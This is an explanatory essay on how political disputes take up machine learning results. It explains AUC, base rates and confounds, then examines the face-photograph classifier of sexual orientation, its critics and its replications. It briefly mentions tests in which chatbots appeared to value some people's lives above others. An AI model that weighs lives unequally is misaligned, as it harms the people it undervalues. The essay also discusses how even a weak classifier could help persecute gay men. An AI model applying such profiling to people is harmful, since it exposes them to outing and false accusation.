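# How political debates take up and reinterpret machine learning findings

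## What a prediction result shows and what political arguments add to it

In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Much of it is prediction in a technical sense, meaning that the program takes data about a person, such as a photograph or a scan, and guesses a fact about that person that somebody has already recorded. Since the late 2010s, several such results have quickly entered political debate. Researchers have reported models that guess sexual orientation from a photograph of a face, race from an X-ray and sex from a brain scan. Others have reported tests in which chatbots appeared to value some people's lives above others. People with opposing politics then cited the same findings to support opposite conclusions.

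Some of the political disagreement over machine learning findings is about whether the numbers are right, but much of it is about what follows from them. Those arguments are hard to judge without knowing a few statistical terms and checking which claim each number supports.

### How researchers train and test a classifier

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign new examples to categories. It learns to predict only the *label*, which is the category recorded for each person in the data. The label may differ from what people care about. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At one of them, Mount Sinai in New York, software labelled an X-ray "pneumonia" when it found that the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as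 at least a possibility. A model trained on those X-rays learns to predict what radiologists wrote, which only partly matches who was ill. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes this as a drawback of all quantitative work on people, because the analyst commits to studying proxies instead of the real object of interest.

Researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train the model on the largest part, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until its guesses fit the labels. The pneumonia model had almost seven million parameters. Researchers use the second part to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and they keep the third aside to test the model. The model produces a score for each new film, and somebody has to pick the cut-off above which the film is flagged.

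Researchers usually summarise a classifier's performance by its *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one film with pneumonia and one without, a model with an AUC of 0.8 gives the pneumonia film the higher score four times in five. The share of people it classifies correctly can be very different, because that also depends on the cut-off. Zech and colleagues tested a model on films from Indiana and found an AUC of 0.815. With the cut-off set low enough to catch at least 95 per cent of the pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might set it, the model classified 24 per cent of the films correctly.

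The reason is the *base rate*, the share of a population that belongs to the category. In Indiana it was 1 per cent, or 39 films out of 3,807. *Precision* is the share of the people flagged by a classifier who belong to the category. The model flagged about 2,900 of the Indiana films, including 38 of the 39 cases, which gives a precision of 1.3 per cent. At Mount Sinai, where about a third of the films carried the label, the same model had nearly the same AUC (0.805) but a precision of 49 per cent. The first case applies the same arithmetic to a classifier of sexual orientation used on 1,000 men.

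An *out-of-sample test* uses people, and ideally a whole dataset, not used to train the model. The Indiana test met both conditions because no Indiana films were used in training. The model's AUC was higher, at 0.931, on unseen films from the two hospital systems that supplied the training data. A fall of that size on outside data is common enough to worry about, but it is not inevitable. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a small network to spot breast cancer metastases in tissue from one Dutch hospital. It scored 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on slides from another.

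Philosophers of science contrast prediction with accommodation, which is building a theory to fit existing evidence, and many of them think prediction confirms a theory more strongly. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a right answer on fresh data from the same source as the training data is still accommodation, because training selected the model for exactly the patterns that data contains. Data from elsewhere gives a mixed case. These terms may not suit software, but when the test and training data come from the same source, "the model predicts X" describes a much smaller achievement than the phrase suggests. This is still normal in some fields. The systematic review *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, which covers work up to June 2026, found that only 27 per cent of 33 studies had tested a model on outside data.

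The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 reflects a *confound*, something that differs between the groups in the data and lets a model succeed for a reason other than the one claimed. In the pneumonia study, the confound was the hospital. Mount Sinai's films were nearly thirty times as likely to carry the pneumonia label as those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the other source of training data, so a model that could tell where a film came from could often predict the label without detecting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found that ranking films by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. They then rebuilt the training data to vary how pneumonia was distributed between the two sites. When it was equally common at both, the model scored 0.739 on films from familiar hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai,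 the score rose to 0.899 at the familiar hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

Matching is another way to expose a confound. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When the model was retested on X-rays from patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, recent falls, scanner type and other variables, its AUC fell to 0.52, which is about chance. Another team's fracture model stayed at 0.99 after a similar test that matched patients on fewer variables. The original scores could not have shown which model's performance would drop after matching.

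### Four claims and what each one needs

Political arguments about classifiers tend to run together four claims:

- A *predictability claim* is that a model can guess a label from certain data better than chance.
- A *mechanism claim* is about which features make the prediction possible.
- An *origin claim* is about why the groups differ on those features, for example through biology, upbringing or self-presentation.
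- A *policy claim* is about what law, institutions or people should do in light of the result.

A hypothetical example without politics shows how much a prediction result differs from what political arguments add to it. Suppose a city has two hospitals, Northside and Southside, and a researcher trains a classifier to predict which one took a chest X-ray. On unseen films, it reaches an AUC of 0.99. This directly supports the claim that the hospital can be predicted from the X-ray, provided that the test films resemble those the claim covers. If Southside buys new scanners next year, the claim may no longer hold.

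The local paper reports that Northside patients have different lungs. That is a claim about mechanism, which the 0.99 does not particularly support, because the classifier may be using either the lungs or a metal marker that Northside's technicians place in the corner of the picture. Finding out requires masking the corners or X-raying the same patients at both hospitals. Real data from Zech and colleagues suggest that even masking might not settle the question. Their model for identifying the hospital placed 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films correctly. It had picked up a similar metal token, but the token was hardly necessary. When they divided the image into 49 patches, an average of about 36 were each sufficient alone to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

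*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why a model may predict accurately: it may have found a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of its training data. All three can yield the same score. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) illustrated this by training models on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models did surprisingly well. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports the researchers' explanation that this success was not due to chance, but that the models were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". The predictability claim was therefore true, even though the mechanism claim, which looks much the same, was absurd.

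Suppose someone in the invented city investigates and finds that Northside's patients really do have more lung scarring. The hospital may stand beside a shipyard, it may employ the city's only lung specialists and so receive other doctors' worst cases, or some families in the district may share an inherited condition. More X-rays of the same patients would not settle which of these rival origin claims is right, but employment histories, referral records and family studies could.

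Suppose the shipyard caused the scarring. One councillor wants a bigger budget for Northside because its patients are sicker. Another wants the shipyard's owners to pay and the budget to stay the same. They agree about the classifier, the scarring and its cause, but they came to the meeting with different views about who owes what to whom.

A high score also doesn't show that a category is a natural kind, because a model can score almost perfectly on administrative and physical categories alike. Which hospital took an X-ray is an administrative fact, and the model of Zech and colleagues correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH films. A broken hip is a physical break in a bone whatever anybody calls it, and the better of the two fracture models had an AUC of 0.99. Finding a marker in the corner of the X-ray doesn't show that a category is merely social either, since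 Northside's patients might have scarred lungs as well.

### Why a model that predicts well may explain badly

One way to look for the mechanism behind a predictable outcome is to examine which features the model relied on. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) describes a common error in this approach, in which researchers use a model tuned for prediction to explain a phenomenon without considering the tradeoff between prediction and explanation.

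Part of the cost is deliberate distortion. In the classical account a model's prediction error is the sum of two terms,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far off the guesses are on average and variance is how much they swing from one training sample to the next. A modeller who wants accurate guesses will happily accept more bias if it buys a larger cut in variance, and so a wrong model can out-predict the correct one. The LASSO, a common technique, does this by shrinking the weights of many variables to zero, whether or not their true effects are zero. If a researcher then prints a map of the few features that "matter", the map is sparse partly because the method makes things sparse. Very large neural networks can escape this trade-off, but Del Giudice points out that they pay in another currency: they may represent the phenomenon faithfully in a form so convoluted that nobody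 can read it.

Many different models can predict equally well while ranking the features differently, especially when the features carry overlapping information. This is called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It is likely with the hospital X-rays because clues to the hospital appear all over the image. One model might rely on the corner marker and another on the brightness of the background. Either model gives at best a partial account of how Northside differs from Southside, but it would be wrong to conclude from their disagreement that the hospitals' X-rays do not really differ.

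That last mistake matters in politics because sceptics make it as readily as enthusiasts. Del Giudice finds both versions in the dispute over sex and the brain (covered in a separate case) and in research on emotion. In 2016, Saarimäki and colleagues classified people's emotions from brain scans and inferred from the classifier's accuracy that basic emotions have distinct "neural signatures". The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett observed in 2017 that the patterns differed from study to study, and counted this as perhaps the strongest evidence for the rival theory that emotions have no fixed signature. But models tuned for prediction would produce different patterns even if the signatures were stable. Del Giudice notes that either theory could still be true, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. His suggested remedies include examining a whole set of well-performing models instead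 of the single best one, though he holds that only explicit reasoning about causes can distinguish a cause from a useful correlate.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan disputes part of this diagnosis. She argues that the obstacle to understanding is a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity. She compares two equally opaque networks, one that detects melanoma from photographs of moles and one that guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The melanoma model can add to doctors' understanding because they already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. No comparable body of knowledge connects the shape of a face to the origins of sexual orientation. Her other example is a completely transparent model that at first lacked such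 evidence. The economist Thomas Schelling used coins on a checkerboard to show that neighbourhoods segregate even if everyone merely wants 30 per cent of their neighbours to be of their own kind. His model explained no actual city until researchers gathered evidence on what real residents prefer.

Philosophers disagree about how much people can explain with a model whose workings they can't understand. Sullivan puts more weight on the evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon than on whether the model is legible, and this emphasis seems more useful for political uses of classifiers. With a perfectly legible face classifier, people could see which parts of the picture mattered, but they would still argue about why.

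### From a biological origin to a political conclusion

People drew political conclusions from supposed facts of nature long before classifiers existed, and Lowe (2022), in *Biological Explanations of Social Inequalities*, examines how they do so. His main example is a 2005 speech in which Larry Summers, then president of Harvard, suggested that one reason for the shortage of women in top science posts was a difference in "intrinsic aptitude" at the very high end. Explaining an inequality is not the same as justifying it. Someone could accept what Summers said and conclude that schools should spend more on teaching girls mathematics. But Lowe argues that the distinction becomes less clear in cases like this, because an inequality that comes from biology seems difficult or impossible to remedy through public policy. Defenders of existing arrangements have found such explanations appealing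 for that reason.

The argument needs two more premises, that policy cannot easily change what is biological, and that what policy cannot easily change is acceptable or at least not worth fighting. Either premise can be false. Poor eyesight is often inherited, but glasses correct it. Lowe recounts that John Stuart Mill traced the subjection of women to men's greater physical strength, a biological explanation, and meant it as an indictment. The opposite argument has the same gap, because showing that a difference comes from upbringing or custom does not show that a government can or should remove it.

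Lowe goes further and recommends a general scepticism towards biological explanations of social inequality, one that enough evidence can overcome. He recommends it because people have repeatedly attributed an inequality to nature, only for it to shrink or vanish when social conditions changed. The columnist George Will had defended Summers by calling for an open mind, and in the same spirit one might object that each hypothesis should be judged on its own evidence. Lowe replies that the record of past explanations is also evidence, so we can doubt a new one before we know its details, as we would doubt a neighbour's story of being abducted by aliens.

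The reply is fair but limited. Lowe does not count successes and failures, and says that a full survey would be impossible. His case against Summers also relies on experiments about stereotype threat, the idea that fear of confirming a stereotype lowers test scores, and he notes that scholars dispute the size of that effect. His argument concerns only unequal shares of social goods such as jobs and income. A classifier that tells male from female brain scans shows that the scans differ, but someone must still connect that difference to salaries before it can explain them.

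Lowe's account is strongest in explaining why these disputes become so heated. He holds that a poorly supported biological explanation of inequality is offensive as well as mistaken, because it weakens a fragile norm against justifying oppression. Critics who share that view will treat a loose hypothesis as a moral wrong. Its defenders, who think they have merely raised an empirical question, will see this response as a refusal to look at the facts. Will made the same complaint about political correctness.

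### Uptake, and the choice of cases

*Uptake* is the use of a research finding as evidence by people in a political dispute. The term is neutral and applies whether a campaigner quotes a result accurately and draws a sound conclusion or distorts it. Researchers may also take up findings, as when a scientific movement uses machine learning to support its side (the brain-scan case has an example).

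All seven cases start from a published measurement. In each, people of differing politics interpreted the result, and later work tested either the result or their interpretations. The selection includes only findings that caused a dispute, so it cannot show how often machine learning results become political, though presumably most never do.

Five of the cases concern models that classify people. The other two concern how language models themselves weigh lives and rate job applicants, and they start from a claim that a model made certain choices when tested. The questions about mechanism, origin and policy still apply, but a chatbot's preferences originate in its training, which people designed.

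## Sexual orientation from photographs of faces

In September 2017, Michal Kosinski of Stanford's Graduate School of Business and Yilun Wang released a paper reporting that a computer could usually pick out the gay person from a pair of photographs. *The Economist* put it on its cover, and two large American advocacy groups called it junk science. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published the paper in 2018. Two other researchers have since each repeated the experiment on new photographs and found a weaker result for men. Much of the debate before these replications was about whether the computer had learned something about faces or about the pictures people choose to post.

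### What the model did

For *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), Wang and Kosinski used an existing network, VGG-Face, built to recognise the same person in different photographs. VGG-Face turns any picture of a face into 4,096 numbers, and they wanted to know whether those numbers also carry information about sexual orientation.

The photographs came from public profiles on an American dating website. The researchers included only users aged 18 to 40, and only white users because the site had too few others. They labelled people as gay if they were looking for partners of their own sex. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people remained after cleaning, with gay and straight men and women in equal numbers. Wang and Kosinski compressed the 4,096 numbers for each picture to 500 and fed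 them to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that multiplies each number by a weight and turns the total into a probability. They trained it on 95% of the users, scored the rest, and repeated this until every user had a score from a model that had not been trained on their pictures. This guards against memorising individuals, but the model could still have learned patterns specific to the website.

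Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model gave the gay man the higher score 81 per cent of the time. For women, the figure was 71 per cent, though some accounts, including one on the sociology site The Society Pages, give 74. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women. Human judges were correct 61 per cent of the time for men and 54 per cent for women.

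Each of these figures is an AUC written as a percentage. It measures accuracy at picking out the gay man from a pair of men, exactly one of whom is gay, a task that seldom comes up outside a laboratory.

The comparison with people also needs care, because the model was trained on thousands of labelled pictures from the same website as the test pictures. Human performance also varies a good deal with the material. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, cites one experiment in which judges did no better than chance on dating profiles and another in which they reached 70 per cent after watching ten-second silent video clips.

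### A thousand men

In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang give an example that is much more informative than the headline figures. It involves 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91, about what the study achieved with five photographs per man. About seven of 100 men drawn at random would be gay, compared with 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores. The top 30 include 23 gay men, and the top 10 include nine. The remaining columns below are calculated from these counts.

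| Men flagged as gay | Gay | Straight | Precision | Share of the 70 gay men found | Share of all 1,000 men classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 13% | 93.8% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 77% | 33% | 94.6% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 47% | 67% | 92.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0% | 93.0% |

The last row shows a rule that calls everyone straight. Critics objected that this useless rule is right 93 per cent of the time, more than the classifier's 91 per cent, and Kosinski and Wang agreed before explaining why raw accuracy is a poor measure. They conceded too much, because a share of pairs (91 per cent) can't be meaningfully compared with a share of men (93 per cent). When both are scored by the share of men classified correctly, the classifier in their example narrowly beats the rule at two of the three cut-offs.

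The example assumes that 7 per cent of men are gay, but that figure depends on how the question is asked. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, surveyed 8,000 Americans. About 6 per cent called themselves homosexual, gay or lesbian, about 4 per cent felt attraction only to their own sex, and 10 per cent of the men reported some sexual or romantic attraction to men. If the base rate is 4 per cent and the classifier still flags two thirds of the gay men and 6 per cent of the straight men, the same rates as in the top 100, it flags about 27 gay men and 55 straight men. Precision then falls from 47 per cent to about a third.

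Precision also falls if there is only one photograph of each man. Roughly, if the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.91 puts 44 gay men in the top 100, close to the 47 in the example. The single-photograph AUC of 0.81 gives about 30, and the 0.68 that Leuner found for men on new pictures gives about 17, still more than twice the seven expected from a random draw.

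The comparison with medicine is harder to defend. Kosinski and Wang call the classifier "very accurate" and compare it to mammograms, at 85 per cent, and modern tools for diagnosing Parkinson's disease, at 90 per cent. Only the five-photograph figure for men reaches either number. Kosinski and Wang also don't specify in their author note what the 85 per cent measures. It could be the share of cancers that mammograms find, the share of healthy women they clear, the share of all results that are right, or the AUC.

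Even a matching AUC would be weak evidence of usefulness. In Indiana, the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues matched the single-photograph AUC for men, yet nearly every X-ray it flagged was a false alarm. Doctors can tolerate false alarms from mammograms because more imaging or a biopsy then shows who has cancer, but no such follow-up test exists for a guess about a stranger's sexuality. A mammogram is also a standardized picture of the tissue where the tumour would be, whereas people choose their own dating photographs to attract somebody.

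### From "strong support" to "not about origins"

The scores support the claim that sexual orientation can be predicted from photographs of faces. The 2017 preprint also made a claim about the origin of sexual orientation, based on the prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, same-sex attraction arises when male fetuses get too little exposure to androgens (male hormones) or female fetuses get too much. Androgens also shape the face, so the theory predicts that gay men will have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones. Consistent with this prediction, Wang and Kosinski reported that gay men in their data tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. KQED quoted the paper's conclusion that the results "provide strong support" for the theory.

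In the abstract of the journal version, Wang and Kosinski used softer wording, describing the findings as "consistent with" the theory. But they also wrote there that their findings "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation". In the body of the article, they wrote that differences such as the shape of the nose or jaw were most likely due to "developmental factors". In the later author note, they insist that the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins", despite some people's attempts to read it that way, but the abstract's claim about origins supports that reading.

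The preprint used the classifier as evidence for the theory, but the author note uses the theory to defend the classifier, arguing that the differences it found must be real because a widely accepted theory predicts them. Each can support the other a little, but together they can't persuade anyone who doubts both. The theory's prediction of more feminine faces also gives no reason to attribute the differences to bone structure rather than makeup or camera angle, since any of the three can make a face look more feminine in a picture.

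One result in the published abstract suggests that the theory could explain little of the score in any case. Wang and Kosinski tried models aimed only at telling men from women, reasoning that gay men's faces should look more like women's and lesbians' more like men's. These models detected gay men with 57 per cent accuracy and gay women with 58 per cent. Most of the main model's success with men therefore came from something not captured by this measure of how masculine or feminine a face looks.

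### The quarrel of September 2017

Kosinski and Wang present their study as a warning. They argue that gay people were already at risk, whether or not anyone published such research, because companies and governments were running face recognition on pictures of billions of people and inventors had filed patents on reading personal traits from faces. They used only standard tools and say they built nothing that could help someone invade people's privacy. They think privacy law might restrain Facebook or Google but won't stop hackers or foreign intelligence services, so the safety of gay people ultimately depends on human rights and tolerant societies.

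The Human Rights Campaign (HRC) and GLAAD, two American organisations that campaign for LGBTQ people, thought the paper itself was dangerous. In a joint statement, they denied that technology can identify someone's sexual orientation and urged the press to debunk the study. They feared that a brutal regime might use such work to persecute people it believed to be gay. This could happen even if the classifier did not work, because a government looking for a pretext could still cite the Stanford paper's figure of 91 per cent.

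Several of the groups' criticisms were fair. The study included no people of colour or bisexuals, and openly gay people of similar ages on one dating site may well pose and style their hair in similar ways. Other criticisms were mistaken. The groups said that the study had not been peer reviewed, but the journal had already reviewed and accepted it. They also said that a model with 81 per cent accuracy would identify straight men as gay nearly 20 per cent of the time. But the 81 per cent figure measures how well the model compared pairs of men, so it does not give an error rate for individuals. In the example of the thousand men, flagging the top 100 wrongly includes 53 of the 930 straight men, or 6 per cent, and a stricter cut-off includes fewer.

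Kosinski and Wang replied on September 11. They accused the groups of a "smear campaign" and of relying on the opinion of a lawyer and a marketer with no scientific training. They wrote that their paper might be wrong, and that they hoped it was, but that only science and replication could show that. In a point-by-point response to the statement, they said the 20 per cent figure was what they had reported, and so failed to correct an elementary misreading of their own result.

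The advocacy groups also faced criticism in the LGBTQ press. LGBTQ Nation, a news site, ran an article that called their statement silly, and Kosinski and Wang recommended it to their readers. They also recommended a post on a Psychology Today blog named *The Conservative Social Psychologist*, with a title about populism coming to science. The title resembled George Will's complaint, made in defence of Larry Summers, that people reject findings because they dislike them. The complaint had some force here, because the advocacy groups issued a flat denial within days of the paper's release and had no data of their own.

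People who defend gay rights on the ground that gay people are born that way can use the hormone theory to support their case. If hormones determine a person's sexual orientation before birth, nobody chooses it, and trying to change it through preaching or treatment is both futile and cruel. Photographs add almost nothing to that argument. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the hormonal explanation of the faces, but they still quote David Satcher, who wrote in 2001, as US Surgeon General, that no valid evidence shows that sexual orientation can be changed. A biological origin can also be used against gay people, since someone hostile to them could accept the claim of "underexposure" to androgens and call it a defect to prevent.

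Greggor Mattson, a critic of the paper from the start, also found it patronising for outsiders to warn of this danger on the queer community's behalf. He wrote that queer artists and organisations had already been studying it, as had the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

### Faces or photographs?

Wang and Kosinski had better reasons for thinking that the model used faces than their angriest critics allowed. VGG-Face is meant to ignore whatever changes between two pictures of the same person, such as lighting or a haircut. They cropped the pictures closely and used heatmaps to check that the model relied more on the face than on the background. A model that received only the outline of the face was right for over 70 per cent of pairs of men and over 60 per cent of pairs of women, and it is difficult to change the shape of a jaw by grooming. The main model did about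 as well on Facebook profile pictures as on the dating photographs. They also point out that human judges did no better on the dating photographs than other judges had done on standardised laboratory portraits, so the dating photographs apparently did not contain many obvious clues.

Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, both then researchers at Google, and the Princeton psychologist Todorov responded with a survey and photographs. They asked 8,000 people 77 yes-or-no questions, many of them about appearance, and found differences between gay and straight respondents that are also visible in the composite faces Wang and Kosinski published. Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them.

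These answers were enough for a crude classifier that guesses which of two women is a lesbian, given that one of them is. If only one woman wears eyeshadow, it picks the other, and otherwise it picks at random. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that this rule is right 63 per cent of the time. Adding six questions, about makeup, lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking oneself in glasses and working outdoors, raised the accuracy to 70 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the neural network with one photograph. Height, a physical trait that does differ slightly between the groups, gave only 51 per cent.

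The result for women is striking, but the essay has no matching figure for men, for whom the network's score of 81 per cent was more impressive. Some of the survey answers, such as whether somebody works outdoors, are also things a camera does not record. And a rule that does as well as the network may differ from the rule the network follows, the same problem Del Giudice found in brain research. The survey establishes that self-presentation carries enough information to produce a score like the one for women, but not how much of the network's score came from self-presentation.

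The survey is stronger evidence against the hormonal explanations of particular features. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that the faint beard in the composite of gay men might reflect low androgen exposure in the womb. In the survey, straight men under 31 were 75 per cent more likely than gay or same-sex attracted men of their age to have serious facial hair, but men in their forties had equal amounts whichever sex they preferred. Fashion explains that pattern more easily than a lifelong effect of hormones before birth. Wang and Kosinski had also linked straight men's darker faces to testosterone, which affects skin pigment, but straight men in the survey were 29 per cent more likely to work outdoors, which could also darken their skin.

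Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed that camera angle could explain the differences in jaws and noses. A picture taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, which matches the "masculine" pattern. They suggested that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women high, while gay people hold it directly in front. They also had evidence that VGG-Face's output varies with such things more than its purpose suggests, since another researcher, Tom White, had used it to tell smiling from neutral faces 92 per cent of the time. The Facebook test does not rule out their explanation, because people choose their Facebook pictures as carefully as their dating pictures. In an earlier study, human judges identified gay men with 58 per cent accuracy from Facebook photographs the men had posted themselves, but with 52 per cent accuracy when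 friends had posted the pictures.

The hypothesis about angles is ingenious, but in 2017 the direct evidence for it was thin: the position of nostrils and eyebrows in the composites, a wedding photographer's advice and some of the critics' own selfies. The critics also dispute Kosinski and Wang's view that human judges do equally well with laboratory pictures, citing several studies in which judges did no better than chance once the researchers had standardised pose, lighting and makeup.

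*Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, suggested photo filters as another possible confound and complained that Wang and Kosinski had not named their data source. The post reports that Kosinski had told The Economist this was deliberate, as a deterrent. The secrecy protects users, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find a confound specific to the website.

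Gelman, Mattson and Dan Simpson made a more general case in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (2018). A later post on Gelman's blog, *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024), quotes them denying that there is a pure biological signal of sexual orientation for an instrument to read. They argue that people signal to one another in particular places and for particular reasons, so researchers who remove that context to be objective lose much of what they meant to study. According to Leuner's summary, their more statistical objections are that gay people are a minority, so a classifier has to be extremely accurate to be useful in the general population, and that sorting everyone into gay or straight hides the model's uncertainty. They would add a third answer, "unsure".

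The first of these points is right about most uses but not all. A precision of 47 per cent is little help to someone who needs to be correct about one particular man, but it is very useful to someone drawing up a list of suspects. Adding an "unsure" category would make the results more honest, but it would also leave many gay men unidentified. Among the thousand men, a classifier that labelled only the top ten would be right about nine of them and would miss the other 61 gay men.

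### Two new sets of photographs

Leuner collected 20,910 pictures of 10,372 people from three dating sites, this time without limiting them to one race or country. He rebuilt the model and got an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women from one photograph, whereas the original model had scored higher for men. A second model, which used only the positions of points on the face, scored 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women. The outline of the face, which Wang and Kosinski had emphasized, was among the least informative features in Leuner's data, and the eyes were the most informative.

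He then shrank each picture to a grid of five pixels by five, which removed the shape of the jaw and nose and left only patches of colour and brightness. A model trained on those patches scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, as well as the measurements of facial shape had done.

Several of Leuner's other tests went against the critics' favourite explanations. The AUC for men was still about 0.67 when he balanced the sample so that beards were equally common among gay and straight men, and when he did the same for glasses. He also ran his models on pairs of pictures in which Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov had posed as stereotypically straight and then as stereotypically gay. The models always gave both pictures of each person the same label. However, this test used only six pictures of three people, and Leuner notes that similar lighting and clothes may have contributed to the matching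 labels.

He writes that head pose has no correlation with sexual orientation, but this overstates his results. He found correlations, most of them statistically significant, and the largest was 0.16, for how far men tilt their heads. These are weak, and no single angle could explain the scores, so the critics are right about camera angle only as one small contribution among several. The plots also show that straight women favour a high camera more than lesbians do, as the critics had guessed.

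The thesis has a problem similar to that of the hospital X-rays, because a model could score well by recognising which website a picture came from. Leuner's main site had too few gay users, so he added one site for gay men and another for gay women. Before filtering, these two supplied about 91 per cent of his pictures of gay people, and every picture of a straight person came from the main site. Leuner mentions that sites may compress pictures differently and leave traces that a model can detect. Such processing, or a site's customs about lighting, might well affect a five-by-five grid of colours. His results are consistent with the original finding, but they support it less strongly than they appear to.

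Dawei Wang (not the Yilun Wang of the original paper) avoided this by using a single American dating site. In a doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), Wang matched gay and straight users on age and number of pictures, which left 5,124 men and 10,340 women, all white. The rebuilt model had an average AUC of 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women, rising to 0.80 and 0.73 with five photographs. The journal that had published the original paper also published this work, as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022).

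Dawei Wang's most telling experiments covered or blurred the face. He covered the middle of each picture with increasingly large rectangles, until only a border making up 3.3 per cent of the image was left, and the model beat chance at every stage. A border in a tightly cropped portrait may contain some hair as well as background. The model also beat chance when he blurred each picture down to a single pixel, which held only the average red, green and blue values.

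He also compared the brightness of the face with that of the background. Gay men's faces were lighter on average than straight men's, as in the original study, but their backgrounds were lighter too, by a similar amount. The difference is small, with sexual orientation accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variation in brightness among the men. Testosterone may darken skin, but it can't affect the background, so skin pigment is no longer the obvious explanation.

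It is less clear how much of the whole score comes from presentation. Wang trained a model on twelve attributes, such as smiling, glasses and the angle of the head, and it reached 0.61 for women and 0.55 for men. He calls the women's score almost comparable to the 0.70 from the full image, which is generous, since 0.61 is only about halfway from chance to 0.70. For men, the twelve attributes get about a third of the way from chance to the full-image score. Wang thinks facial structure and presentation probably both contribute, and that dating photographs are the wrong material for separating their effects. That would require portraits taken in a laboratory, with hair, glasses and background excluded.

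Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. That is fair for the claim that sexual orientation can be predicted from photographs of faces, but only partly fair for the size of the effect in men, which fell from 0.81 to 0.68 in one study and 0.66 in the other. Dawei Wang's figure also generally draws on more than one photograph per man where more were available. The claim about mechanism was the least well supported, because so much of the information remained without a recognisable face.

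Doubts about the original data also remain unresolved. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* describes a reanalysis by anonymous researchers. Wang and Kosinski had randomly dropped some users to balance their groups. The anonymous researchers shuffled the posted data and repeated that step five million times, and never got fewer than 3,994 gay men or 3,760 lesbians, whereas the article reports 3,947 and 3,441. When they refitted the model after reshuffling a later version of the files, every AUC was below 0.57. They concluded that someone had put the data in order by hand.

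Gelman did not think this was the only possible explanation, and he had not run the code. The posted files also differ from the originals, because the researchers had removed variables and added noise to protect users. They warned that results might be "minimally different", but a drop from 0.81 to below 0.57 is larger than that. An error in the reshuffling that separated people's faces from their labels would also push the score towards 0.5. The charge is serious but unproven, which makes the two replications more important, since neither relied on those files.

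Recent work has shifted from studying people to studying the models themselves. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) examines vision-language models, which learn from both images and text. The researchers generated faces for different sexual orientations, trained a small classifier on them, and measured which parts of the face it relied on. It relied heavily on hair when the faces looked female, which the researchers take as a sign that the models may reproduce and exaggerate sexist stereotypes. The faces were generated, so the finding doesn't show how real lesbians wear their hair, but it gives a reason to distrust a vision-language model's judgment of whether a stranger is gay, since that judgment may be based on a stereotype rather than evidence.

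### Why "AI cannot tell" was also wrong

HRC and GLAAD denied that technology could identify a person's sexual orientation from a photograph. The data contradict this, although they could have defended the weaker claim that nobody can do so with any confidence for a stranger. On new photographs the AUC has been between 0.66 and 0.77, which is well above chance but far from certainty. The critique about grooming doesn't support the denial, because even if the technology relies on eyeshadow and glasses, it still reveals people's orientation. The critics' own seven questions identified orientation correctly in 70 per cent of pairs of women.

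A weak classifier can also be dangerous when used by people who want to persecute gay men. In the example, flagging the top 100 narrows the search from 1,000 men to 100 and finds two thirds of the gay men in the original group. The list also includes 53 straight men, which is a serious objection for anyone who cares about false accusations, but a secret police force may not care.

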